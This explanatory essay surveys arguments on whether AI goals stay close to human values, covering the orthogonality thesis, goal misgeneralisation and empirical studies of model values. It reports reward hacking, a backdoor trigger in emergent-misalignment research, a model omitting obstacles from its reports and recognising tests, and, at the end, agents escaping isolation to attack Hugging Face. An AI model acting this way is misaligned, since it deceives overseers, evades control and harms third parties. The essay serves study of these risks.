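*Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this change also depended on a particular history. It attributes much of the decline of slavery to the Christian belief that God made all people equal in standing. It also notes that there has been little time to learn whether a society can keep such ideals for a century or two without a deeply held religion. Historians may dispute how much religion contributed compared with slave revolts or economic change, but the conclusion for step 2 is the same either way, because none of these causes was a change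 in biology.

Greater knowledge can bring people's values closer together in practice. The same supplement gives the example of leaded petrol. Once it was clear enough that lead was damaging children's brains, politicians who disagreed about government and business could agree to act, because none of them wanted children harmed. Sarma and Hay make a similar point with two friends choosing a restaurant. One proposes Indian food and the other Italian, but the first wants something spicy and the second wants noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit them both. They suggest that some conflicts between cultures might turn out to be like this. Others clearly are not, since a father and daughter may both know all the relevant facts and still disagree about which of them should decide whom she marries.

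### Whether human values would stay together under great power

Surveys record what people want in ordinary life, where nobody has the power to rearrange the world. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what would happen to people's agreement if they had that power. He considers the common argument that an AI whose values differ slightly from human values would produce a worthless world if it pursued its own values with enough power. He points out that the same argument can be applied to people.

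Two goals can lead to the same actions in familiar situations and to different actions elsewhere. Carlsmith borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to railway lines in the San Francisco area. Several lines share a track for many stops, then go to opposite ends of the region. Similarly, under nearly every moral system, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong, because people formed these systems with such everyday cases in mind. Agreement on those cases is therefore weak evidence of agreement on unfamiliar questions such as what to do with a galaxy.

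Carlsmith's clearest human example compares two kinds of utilitarian. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. In a hospital, both would hand out painkillers. They may have similar temperaments and read the same blogs. But with unlimited power, a classical utilitarian might fill the universe with blissful minds, and a negative utilitarian might prefer it to contain no minds, since that is the surest way to prevent suffering.

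Carlsmith describes the claim that people would converge if they thought about their values carefully enough as a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". If people hold a false belief about whether a bridge will stand, its collapse eventually shows them the error. If there are no moral facts independent of what anyone values, nothing similar corrects a value, and people who remove the contradictions in their own thinking may remove them in different ways. Many people also want things specifically for themselves, their families or their communities, and reflection might not change that, just as it would not have settled who should have Milan.

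Carlsmith thinks many humans with enormous power would do far better than a machine with a random goal. If, as some argue, even small differences in values were disastrous under great power, a person could not trust anyone else, or even himself a year later after reading a moving book. Carlsmith sees this implication as a reason to question the argument's assumptions. If he is right about humans, the argument is too strong, and that might also be relevant to some AI systems.

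There is no direct evidence on this question, since no one has ever held such power. Absolute rulers come closest, and their record is discouraging. But it may be a poor guide to how most people would act, because power attracts unusual people and keeping it can require cruelty that the ruler did not originally want. Agreement in ordinary life seems to give some reason to expect a tolerable result from a randomly chosen human with great power, but not enough to justify trying it. Carlsmith observes that people's present way of living together involves "a heavy dose of not having to find out".

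### What else restrains people

Carlsmith suggests that peace between people depends heavily on a balance of power and partly on shared norms. Human bodies help maintain that balance because nobody is strong enough to defeat everyone else, everybody dies, and nobody can copy himself. People also need each other's work. These limits would restrain people even if their values had nothing in common. Several of them are biological, but they limit what people can do, whereas step 2 is about what people want. No study has measured how much each contributes, but there are historical cases in which one was absent while people's biology stayed the same.

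Rough equality of strength seems to matter a great deal to how people treat each other. Thomas Hobbes observed in *Leviathan* (1651) that even the weakest man can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak to resist them. He thought people would owe these creatures gentle treatment but not justice. He added that Europeans' superiority in power had tempted them to treat the Indians as such creatures, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even humanity. The two sides belonged to one species and had the same basic emotions, but this gave the weaker side little protection once the other was much stronger.

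Mutual dependence also protects people, but only if they can withhold what others need. Plantation owners in the Americas depended completely on enslaved workers, who could not refuse to work without risking a whipping or death. This dependence gave the owners a reason to keep workers alive, but not to free them, and not always to treat them well enough to survive for long. The early farmers Assadi describes wanted the hunter-gatherers' land, not their labour, so the hunter-gatherers could not have protected themselves by refusing to work.

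Dependence works much better where people can bargain. A reader of Carlsmith's essay made this point by asking whether a selfish person should prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion. Each additional person has somewhat different values and reduces his share of power. Yet he probably lives better in the larger world, presumably because the others grow food, invent medicines and buy what he sells. If so, living among many people with different goals is not bad in itself, and most of the danger comes from having nothing to offer them or no means of defence.

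Mortality limits how long one person's values can prevail, though not how much harm they do in the meantime. Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and before the end of the month his successors announced an amnesty that freed about a million prisoners. He had lost little of his power by then, so he might well have kept those people in the camps for another decade if he had lived. But the Kim family has ruled North Korea for three generations, which suggests that a ruler's death makes change possible but not certain.

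Because people cannot copy themselves, rulers have to act through others with minds of their own. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow planned an assault on the Russian parliament building, but members of the special forces were unwilling to carry it out, and the coup collapsed within days. A ruler with a thousand copies of himself would not have had that difficulty. A ruler also cannot pass his mind on to a successor. His son gets half his genes from his mother and forms his own views as he grows up. The shuffling of genes that keeps the species uniform also prevents any one person from producing a copy of himself. These limits restrain rulers only partly, since rulers have often found enough people willing to obey.

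Without other incentives, shared biology appears to hold human values together most strongly in families. A newborn baby is weak, produces nothing and cannot bargain, yet most parents go to great trouble to keep it alive. Neither a balance of power nor the hope of repayment explains this very well. Sympathy for strangers seems weaker and easier to suppress, judging by the slave trade, but people still donate blood to patients they will never meet, even in countries where donors are not paid.

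The labourer therefore cannot count on the values of powerful strangers to give him a fair share of anything. When they have treated labourers decently, it has often been because they needed their work, feared their anger or had to govern through people who sympathised with them. But he benefits from their biology even if they never think of him, because a world they keep habitable for themselves is habitable for him too. They need breathable air, crops that grow and temperatures a human body can stand, and most of them want these things for their children as well.

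## Why the goals of artificial systems are not bound in the same way

Unlike the labourer and the powerful strangers, an artificial system does not need breathable air or crops. It needs electricity, cooling and spare parts, and it could run on a planet where nothing grows. If anything keeps its goals close to human ones, it has to be the way people build the system.

### The orthogonality thesis

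Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. He pictures intelligence and final goals as the perpendicular axes of a graph, where nearly every point represents a possible mind. On this view, a highly intelligent mind could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi forever, or making as many paperclips as it can from whatever it can reach. The paperclip maker has become the standard example in the debate.

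Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His main argument is that such skill can serve any goal. A chess program, for instance, looks ahead through possible moves and picks the one that leads to the best-scoring position. If a programmer reverses the scores, the same program will search just as thoroughly for ways to lose.

Learning which things are good may not make a very intelligent mind want them. David Hume held that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. A man may know that a restaurant is excellent and still stay at home because he isn't hungry. Bostrom draws support from Hume, but his argument does not depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a stronger desire could override them, or a mind could be extremely intelligent without forming them.

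Bostrom's thesis is about intelligence, which he distinguishes from rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but Bostrom answers that the man could still be superb at planning. Predicting what a powerful system will do requires knowing how well it plans and what it pursues, whether or not its goals are reasonable.

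The words "almost any" allow for several exceptions. A very simple system has too little memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. Sarma and Hay add that the goal affects which abilities a system needs. For example, a program that finds a family's best holiday photographs has to recognise images but doesn't need algebra. The environment can matter too. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, in which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, from a weak version, in which each pairing is possible in at least some environment. It offers counterexamples only to the strong version.

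### From possible goals to likely ones

The orthogonality thesis is a claim only about which minds could exist. A printing press can print any sequence of letters, and almost all sequences are gibberish, yet nearly every printed book makes sense because of how people write books. Similarly, we can't tell from the range of possible minds which ones engineers will produce. Step 3 of the argument therefore also needs some reason to think that goals far from human ones are reasonably likely under the methods people use.

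Writers on the subject have sometimes confused the claim that hostile AI is possible with the claim that it is probable. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the first claim and then proceed as if they had shown the second, which may lead them to give work on AI too high a priority. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) accepts that we shouldn't expect a kind of mind just because it is possible, so it argues separately that even training a network to predict text could lead to dangerous goals.

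Bostrom's one reason for expecting strange goals is that an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, would be easier to create than one with human values. This was more persuasive when people expected programmers to write the goal in code, but even then Petersen doubted that the paperclip goal was simple. A programmer would have to settle many questions before the machine had a definite goal, such as whether staples count, or whether a paperclip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if nobody is left to clip paper with it.

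Bostrom also suggests ways to predict a system's goals. If its designers know how to give it a goal, it will pursue the one they chose, and if they copy it from a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives. Current systems fit neither case well. Engineers do not write a final goal into the network, and the network is not a copy of a brain, although it learns from human writing.

Assuming that the goals will be hostile would be just as hasty. Bostrom repeats Yudkowsky's observation that old science-fiction magazine covers showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as though a giant insect would find human women attractive. Sarma and Hay call this projection of human traits *anthropomorphic bias*, and note that people who expect AI to be like humans nearly always expect it to be malevolent too. Hatred is itself a human trait, so a machine that hated people would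 be much more like them than one that counted grains of sand.

### What takes the place of biology

Natural selection shaped human motives, and sexual reproduction kept them similar across people. Artificial systems also undergo a kind of selection. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) points out that technologies survive if they are useful to their users, and that training speeds up this selection by strengthening successful responses and weakening unsuccessful ones. He infers that this selection favours AI that pleases people over AI that competes with them. He considers flattery the typical fault of such systems, and worries more about chatbots that confirm people's delusions than about those that seek power.

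Selecting artificial systems for usefulness constrains their goals, but less tightly than natural selection constrains the goals of animals. An animal's sense of taste guides it toward what is good for it, but sometimes misleads it, as when a sweet fruit is poisonous. Over millions of years, animals whose taste systematically misled them died out. A company trains a network for only months, using scores from people or from programs people wrote, and those people may not notice a mistake as long as the product sells.

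Artificial systems also don't reproduce sexually, so engineers can change a network's design as much as they like without keeping it compatible with other networks. But all the copies of one trained network are exactly alike, so a million of them may differ less than two human brothers do. If the goal they share is bad, none of them will oppose it.

### How training can produce a goal nobody intended

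Suppose a fruit grower trains a picking robot by reinforcement learning. She wants ripe apples but has no way to measure ripeness, so she gives the robot a point whenever a camera over the crate detects something red and round passing beneath it. In the orchard where the robot trains, every ripe apple is red and every unripe one is green. After thousands of attempts, the robot picks the ripe apples without a mistake.

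After training, the apple-picking robot could be pursuing ripe apples, red apples or a high count on the camera. In the training orchard, each of these goals leads it to pick the same apples and earn the same points. Training adjusts the network using only those points, which don't favour the goal the grower intended. She will find out which goal the robot has only when it works somewhere else.

| Where the robot works | Goal: ripe apples | Goal: red apples | Goal: a high count |
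|---|---|---|---|
| The training orchard | Picks the ripe apples | Picks the ripe apples | Picks the ripe apples |
| An orchard where ripe apples are green | Picks the ripe apples | Leaves them to rot | Leaves them to rot |
| The training orchard, with a red ball in the grass | Ignores the ball | Ignores the ball | Passes the ball under the camera again and again |

One problem is that the score is only a proxy for what the grower wants. Heylighen compares this to schools where teachers drill pupils for the test, and to universities that count publications, so researchers split their results into as many papers as they can. Under *Goodhart's law*, a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target. AI researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system exploits a loophole in its score, as the robot does with the ball.

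Even a score that measured exactly what the designers wanted would not determine which goal the network learns. If the grower could measure ripeness directly, the robot would still earn full marks by going after red apples, because in the training orchard the red apples are the ripe ones. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a system learns a goal that coincides with the intended one in training, then pursues it just as skilfully in conditions where the two differ.

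The number of possibilities grows quickly. If ten kinds of situation never came up in training, and the robot could do one of two things in each, then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of behaviour fit its training record perfectly. Only one of them is what the grower would want in all ten situations. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first rather than pick among them at random, so the count does not give the odds against her. This preference for simple patterns often helps, but it does not help here, because redness is easier to detect than ripeness.

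The grower can improve the robot by adding green varieties and red balls to its training, and each addition rules out some wrong goals. The hardest condition to add is real power, because nobody can safely test what a system would do if people could no longer stop it. During training, people are watching and can correct the system, so a goal that would lead it to resist them may produce the same obedient behaviour as a goal that would not. The two junior employees with opposite plans for their firm likewise behaved alike until one of them became the director.

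This shows that a goal nobody intended can arise without malice, consciousness or a programming error, and that good behaviour in training is only weak evidence that a system has no such goal. It does not show how often training goes wrong.

### Whether kindness was an accident

Some human goals are side effects of natural selection, and kindness may be one of them. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares guess that kindness began as a shortcut for predicting other people. Human ancestors had to predict one another to tell friends from traitors, and because their brains were so similar, the easiest way was to imagine being the other person. The imagined feelings were never quite separate from real ones, which is why people wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe. On this account, friendship, romantic love and family love later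 blurred into a general goodwill because humans were not yet clever enough to manage their alliances by explicit reasoning.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the procedure that trains a network cannot take the same shortcut, because the network does not start with a humanlike brain that it could use as a model of other people. It has no toes and no pain signals, so it has to learn from the outside what a stubbed toe is like for someone else. They compare this to a robot arm, which can lift things without blood even though every living arm needs it. Similarly, an AI might do everything people use sympathy for, such as predicting how others will react, without feeling any sympathy.

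They would not be shocked if only 1% of intelligent alien species cared about outsiders, but they think such care is still more likely in aliens than kindness appearing by itself in an AI. They also do not expect much from raising an AI like a child, because the effects of upbringing on humans depend on human brains.

They admit that their story is oversimplified, and it is a hypothesis about the distant past that would be hard to test. If it is right, machines cannot become kind in the way humans did. They may be able to in other ways, since engineers can reward considerate behaviour directly, in far more situations than any child meets. The grower's difficulty arises again here, because a considerate system and one that has learned what looks considerate would earn the same score. A network trained on human text can predict that someone who hurts a toe will wince, but it is much less clear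 whether the network has any reason to care about the injury.

### Human text as an anchor

Heylighen thinks training text supplies much of what biology does not. People mostly publish arguments and plans that their readers will find acceptable, so a network that learns to continue their writing picks up their values along with their knowledge. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly continue with "wrong" or something similar. Asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it will write about wire and machinery. Heylighen puts the probability that it would suggest human flesh as a raw material at zero, unless perhaps its training text included commentaries on Bostrom.

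Heylighen argues from the limits of computation that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns has 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. There are 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. No computer could examine them all, so an intelligent system needs some way to pick out what is relevant and ignore the rest. Living things use values for this, he argues, and language models get theirs from human writing. In his view, a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips could not tell which possibilities were relevant.

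If this argument held in general, it would also rule out some machines that already exist. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate and no aim except winning. It copes with the enormous number of possible sequences by learning which moves are worth considering. A sense of relevance therefore does not require human values, at least in chess. Heylighen could reply that the real world is far less orderly, but a plan can succeed without being the best possible one, and people have seized power in countries without first working out everything that could go wrong.

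His point about text is stronger. It gives a real reason to expect language models to start much closer to human values than a mind picked at random from all possible minds would, and Bostrom's 2012 paper did not consider such systems. Still, the argument has at least two weaknesses. Human writing includes war memoirs, crime novels and propaganda, and a good predictor has to be able to continue those as well. Predicting people also requires knowledge of what they value, but it is possible to have that knowledge without sharing their values, as a confidence trickster does with his victims.

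The other weakness is that prediction is only the first stage of training. Heylighen himself warns that the harder developers push a system to maximise one measure, the more it will look for loopholes and the less it will follow the values it absorbed from text. Reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks pushes systems in this way. He also accepts that a system trying to save a user from dismissal might look for material to blackmail the boss with, and he relies on further training to prevent this. If blackmail can be a plausible continuation, learning to predict text is not enough to keep a system within bounds that people would accept. Researchers have to measure how close the values of present models are to human ones.

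### Minds without a single goal

Heylighen also objects to the idea that a mind has one overriding goal. Animals evolved many separate mechanisms, such as pain, hunger, fear and attachment, which respond to different situations and often conflict. A woman on a diet eats without restraint when she is hungry and remembers the diet when she is full. Heylighen considers this inconsistency useful because an extreme plan that satisfies one concern will usually conflict with another. Language models learn from authors who disagree with each other, so they too have no single measure for ranking everything.

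If he is right, the paperclip maximiser poorly represents the systems people are likely to build, but the argument for caution does not depend on a system having only one goal. Early farmers had as many conflicting desires as anyone else, and they still drove hunter-gatherers off their land. A mixture of goals protects people only if it includes concern for them, and if that concern has enough weight when goals conflict.

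Heylighen further argues that AI has no goals of its own. He thinks drives come from a living thing's need to constantly rebuild itself or die. An AI system does not maintain itself, and it stops if the power fails. Its goals come from its users. In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), the engineer Ali Minai expects this to change. He argues that a robot waiter or nursing attendant would be worse than useless if it needed constant instructions, so a machine as versatile as an animal will need drives such as curiosity and self-preservation. Its values would then emerge from its own body and experience, and any "factory settings" for good behaviour could wear away as it kept learning. Minai thinks the machine's senses and abilities would differ so much from those of humans that it and humans might have no common framework for agreeing on values, just as humans have none with other animals.

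Heylighen and Minai disagree less than they seem to, since Heylighen mainly describes chatbots and Minai describes machines that nobody has built yet. Minai's claim that such machines would need a drive to preserve themselves is also open to doubt, because a system might protect itself just to finish its work, as in Bostrom's account of instrumental convergence.

### Whether intelligence brings moral insight

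Petersen argues that a superintelligent machine might become ethical without anyone making it so. He begins with the unanswered questions about staples and tiny paperclips. No programmer could settle them all in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its own final goal is. This looks impossible at first, because the machine needs a standard to judge whether a goal is mistaken, and meeting that standard would then have been its real final goal all along. Without one, any change to the goal is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing.

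Yet people seem to learn final goals. When Dickens's Scrooge comes to prefer good company to money, readers think he has discovered something. Petersen's explanation is that people start with a vague goal, test its *coherence* (how well it fits with everything else they believe and want), and make it more definite as they remove conflicts.

Coherence has to extend over time too. The philosopher Sharon Street imagined a woman called Hortense who, like Parfit's man, is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes and will cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen takes this to show that a coherent agent must cooperate with its future selves. But for a machine that can copy or divide itself, there is no sharp line between a future self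 and any other successor that carries on its goals. The machine would also be a successor of its own designers, who presumably wanted paperclips for holding paper. The designers' goals are entangled with everyone else's, and Petersen suggests that an agent who tries to make all these goals cohere is doing something very close to ethics.

The argument seems weakest where it moves from helping copies to helping strangers. A machine has a reason to help its copies because they share its goals, but that reason does not extend to people with different goals. Knowing where a goal came from also doesn't commit anyone to serving its source. People know that sexual desire evolved because it leads to children, and they use contraception without feeling that they have misunderstood what they want.

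Petersen concedes that his argument has limits. He cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible, and accepts that a machine with a simple enough goal would have nothing to learn. He puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%, and agrees with Bostrom that people should proceed very carefully.

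### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for extreme risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first premise requires *general intelligence*, the broad kind humans have, but to a greater degree. A program that beats every living chess player can lack this, because it may have no ability outside chess. The second premise requires *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find means to a given goal. A generally intelligent mind could also reflect on its goals, as a person brought up to count sand might one day wonder whether it was worth doing. If the premises use different senses of the word, the conclusion doesn't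 follow from them.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, but asks what criterion it would use. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which in most situations means carrying on as before.

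Häggström describes one case in which a paperclip maximiser would change its goal. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. In return, it promises to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser agrees because this yields more paperclips than refusing would. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't rise above its narrow outlook. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had all along been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim.

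Müller and Cannon also find it arbitrary to assume that a machine built to win at Go could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent but could not realise that killing everyone would be bad. Häggström responds that the machine could consider both thoughts, but would reject the second as false if "bad" meant winning fewer games. The answer is less clear if there are moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone wants, and he leaves that question unsettled.

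Häggström's reply works for a machine that has a definite goal and understands it clearly. Training may instead produce a system with vaguer and conflicting tendencies, and such a system might well revise its goals when it thought about them. The revised goals would not necessarily be closer to human ones. Carlsmith suggests that people may resolve the contradictions in their values in different ways, and this concern applies at least as strongly to a machine that started with different values. Müller and Cannon accept that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

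### Building in a common base

If machines lack people's common biology, engineers might try to supply a substitute. Sarma and Hay propose starting from the motives that humans share with other mammals. They draw on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and the psychotherapist Lucy Biven, who distinguish seven emotional systems in the mammalian brain: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. The machine would begin with a rough model of human values based on these systems and refine it by observing what people do. With a good starting point, it would need fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes while it learned. Sarma and Hay give the example of a household robot that correctly works out that the family cat is nutritious but doesn't understand what the cat means to the family.

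The proposal leaves open whether the machine should use the mammalian emotions as its first guess about people or have them as its own motives. They would be useful as a guess, because a robot that knows about grief will not harm the cat. But few engineers would want to give a powerful machine rage and fear as motives, and care is hard to separate from the other emotions. A mother bear, for example, is dangerous to hikers partly because she cares for her cubs. No one knows how to translate circuits deep in a mammal's brain into the numerical values of a network, either.

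Copying a whole human brain into a computer would avoid the translation, and Bostrom thinks such a copy might keep the original's motives even after people had made it far more intelligent. He warns that the copying or the later improvements could easily corrupt those motives. Even a faithful copy would have the values of one person, and it would escape the limits that Stalin and the Moscow plotters faced, because it would not have to die and could fill every government post with copies of itself.

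## What goals and values current AI systems show

The values of current AI systems depend on how their training turned out, since nobody has yet copied a human brain into a computer. Researchers infer those values from behaviour. They make models choose between outcomes, study what models write to ordinary users, retrain models slightly to see what else changes, and investigate cases in which a model did something nobody asked for.

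### Making models choose between outcomes

A chatbot's answer to a single question about its values is weak evidence, because a different wording may produce a different answer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, therefore looked for consistency across many answers. They collected 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed pairs of them to 23 language models. The model had to choose the state it preferred and reply with only its letter. Each pair appeared in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first.

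The researchers then tried to explain all of a model's choices with one number for each outcome, its *utility*, which varies a little at random from one occasion to the next. If outcome x has an average utility of μ(x) and a standard deviation of σ(x), and outcome y has μ(y) and σ(y), the model should choose x over y with probability

P = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For example, if the averages are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1.41), or about 92%.

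No utilities can fit the choices of a person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, because these preferences form a cycle. A model that chose at random between each pair would form such a cycle in a quarter of all triples of options, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1%. Utilities also explained the choices of large models better than those of small ones. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have developed value systems "in a meaningful sense".

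Consistent answers are weaker evidence of values than they may seem, though. A good novelist could consistently answer 500 such questions as a character would, without sharing any of the character's preferences.

Different models' rankings became more alike as the models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training text is the cause, which would partly support Heylighen's view that human writing gives models a common set of values. But some of those values would dismay most people. The researchers estimated how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another by fitting a logarithmic curve to its choices about different numbers of lives. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, appeared to value one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones. In its choices, it also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

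The findings on power were more reassuring, since more capable models mostly gave low utilities to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force, with some exceptions. But they also gave lower utilities to futures in which their own preferences are reversed. Mazeika and colleagues say this does not mean that present models actively resist changes to their values.

### When a model may answer "no preference"

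In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the model had valued lives unequally because it was forced to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries, first on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, then on a five-point scale with one. On the four-point scale, the model again favoured some countries. On the five-point scale, it answered "no preference" for every pair.

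This weakens the claim that GPT-4o has a deep bias between nations, but it does not fully explain the original result. Someone who is indifferent between two countries, and breaks ties only when forced to, should still prefer saving ten people to saving one. Khan and colleagues averaged the model's ratings and did not recalculate the exchange rates, so their experiment does not explain the ten-to-one figure. The neutral answers could also come from training the model to give polite answers. The experiment does show that what the model chooses when forced to is a poor guide to what it chooses when it can decline.

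The rest of the study found similar instability in five leading models of the time. Khan and colleagues gave them 180 questions from international opinion surveys, then reversed the order of the answers or asked for a number instead of the full text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. In another test, models compared job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Several apparent preferences changed significantly when the models had to give reasons before their ratings.

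The models were also bad at representing particular cultures. Khan and colleagues told a model to answer as people in a given country would, then compared its answers with those of real people there. On average, the difference was about twice as large as the difference between two countries' answers with their best prompt, and about six times as large with a simpler one.

Khan and colleagues still see some value in such measurements, and accept that preferences may be stable in narrower cases. *Utility Engineering* presents each pair of outcomes in both orders and averages the results to correct for one source of error, and its 500 outcomes cover far more than a few questions about nationality. The general finding of consistent rankings is therefore better supported than any individual exchange rate.

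### Values in ordinary conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examined what Claude, the AI company Anthropic's chatbot, wrote to its users, whereas a survey asks about situations that a model may never meet. Of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, the study kept the 308,210 in which the answer required judgement and not only facts. To protect privacy, a Claude model read the conversations and listed the values in them, and people checked samples of the output. For example, if a user complained about a job that suited them badly and Claude suggested ways to reshape it, the answer might count as expressing "personal agency".

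The method found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4% of conversations, professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Values such as "filial piety" also appeared, but three quarters of the values each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of cases. The list included some equivalent of each of the ten value types that Schwartz and Bardi used in their surveys. Claude often repeated a user's values, such as "authenticity", but opposed others, answering "deception" with "honesty". It strongly resisted the user in 3% of conversations, mostly when the request was likely to break Anthropic's rules.

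The study gives good evidence that Claude usually behaved as its makers intended, but much less evidence about what Claude would pursue for its own sake. Huang and colleagues define a value as any consideration of what is good or right that seems to influence an answer, and they make no claim about what lies inside the model. By this definition, a waiter who brings the right dish with a smile is helpful and professional, whatever his own goals are. The model that read Claude's answers also came from the same company, so it may have had the same blind spots.

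Conversations also give a model very little power. *Utility Engineering* asked about outcomes affecting the whole world, but only in hypothetical questions. Neither approach can show what a system would choose if its choice took effect and nobody could reverse it.

Newer models are harder to test because they more often notice that they are being tested. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising evaluations. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently elsewhere.

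Models can also behave better in real work than in tests. In December 2026, OpenAI published an article on how it measures alignment. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* reports one of its findings, that models that reasoned more about how graders would judge them obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. A model may treat a test as a puzzle with no restrictions, and real work as a job with rules. Fixed tests can therefore overstate the danger as well as understate it, and OpenAI combines them with monitoring of real use and with AI agents that search for bad behaviour.

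### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that a little extra training on one narrow task can change a model's conduct elsewhere, which suggests that human text does not always hold a model's values in place. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for computer code and receives code with an undisclosed security hole. The model learned to write such code. It also gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions.

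Training on the same insecure code did not have this effect when the users in the examples said they needed it for a computer security class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter more than the code itself. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular signal appeared in the request. Its answers to other questions turned hostile only when the signal was present, so a tester who did not know about the signal would have found nothing wrong.

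Some questions bring out the effect much more than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* Before the narrow training, they recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question, and found that this activity helped predict how badly the model would answer afterwards. This was true even when the activity came from a model trained only to predict text, not yet to act as an assistant. They also varied the schedule of the narrow training, hoping to find a model that learned the task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, but found no strong example.

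Researchers at OpenAI had already linked the effect to pretraining. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues traced it largely to patterns of internal activity that also appear when a model reads the words of morally dubious characters. On this account, training a model to deceive a user about code makes it more likely to write like a villain.

These results weaken Heylighen's claim that human text supplies what biology does not, since training on 6,000 examples of bad code can apparently make a language model give tyrannical answers to moral questions, such as recommending slavery. Human text seems to give a model many possible characters, and later training selects one. That selection appears easier to disturb than a person's upbringing, since programmers who write sloppy code for a year do not usually adopt such views.

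Some results of the same experiments are reassuring. Wang and colleagues restored normal behaviour by training on a few hundred harmless examples. The model's bad conduct also spread to other things that people consider bad, presumably because human writers associate dishonesty with cruelty. A mind with no trace of human values would have no reason to connect insecure code with tyranny. Nor do these answers show that emergent misalignment gives a model an independent goal. The retrained GPT-4o still answered most of the questions acceptably, and a few hostile sentences don't establish a lasting aim that guides action.

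### The July attack on Hugging Face

Much more evidence from AI systems' actions became available in 2026, when companies were using *AI agents*, language models that carry out long tasks by running programs and using other tools. In July, OpenAI was testing how well such agents could break into software. It intended them to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate, got onto the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

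The research organisation METR, which assesses the abilities and risks of AI systems, investigated the agents with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack, which no human had told them to carry out.

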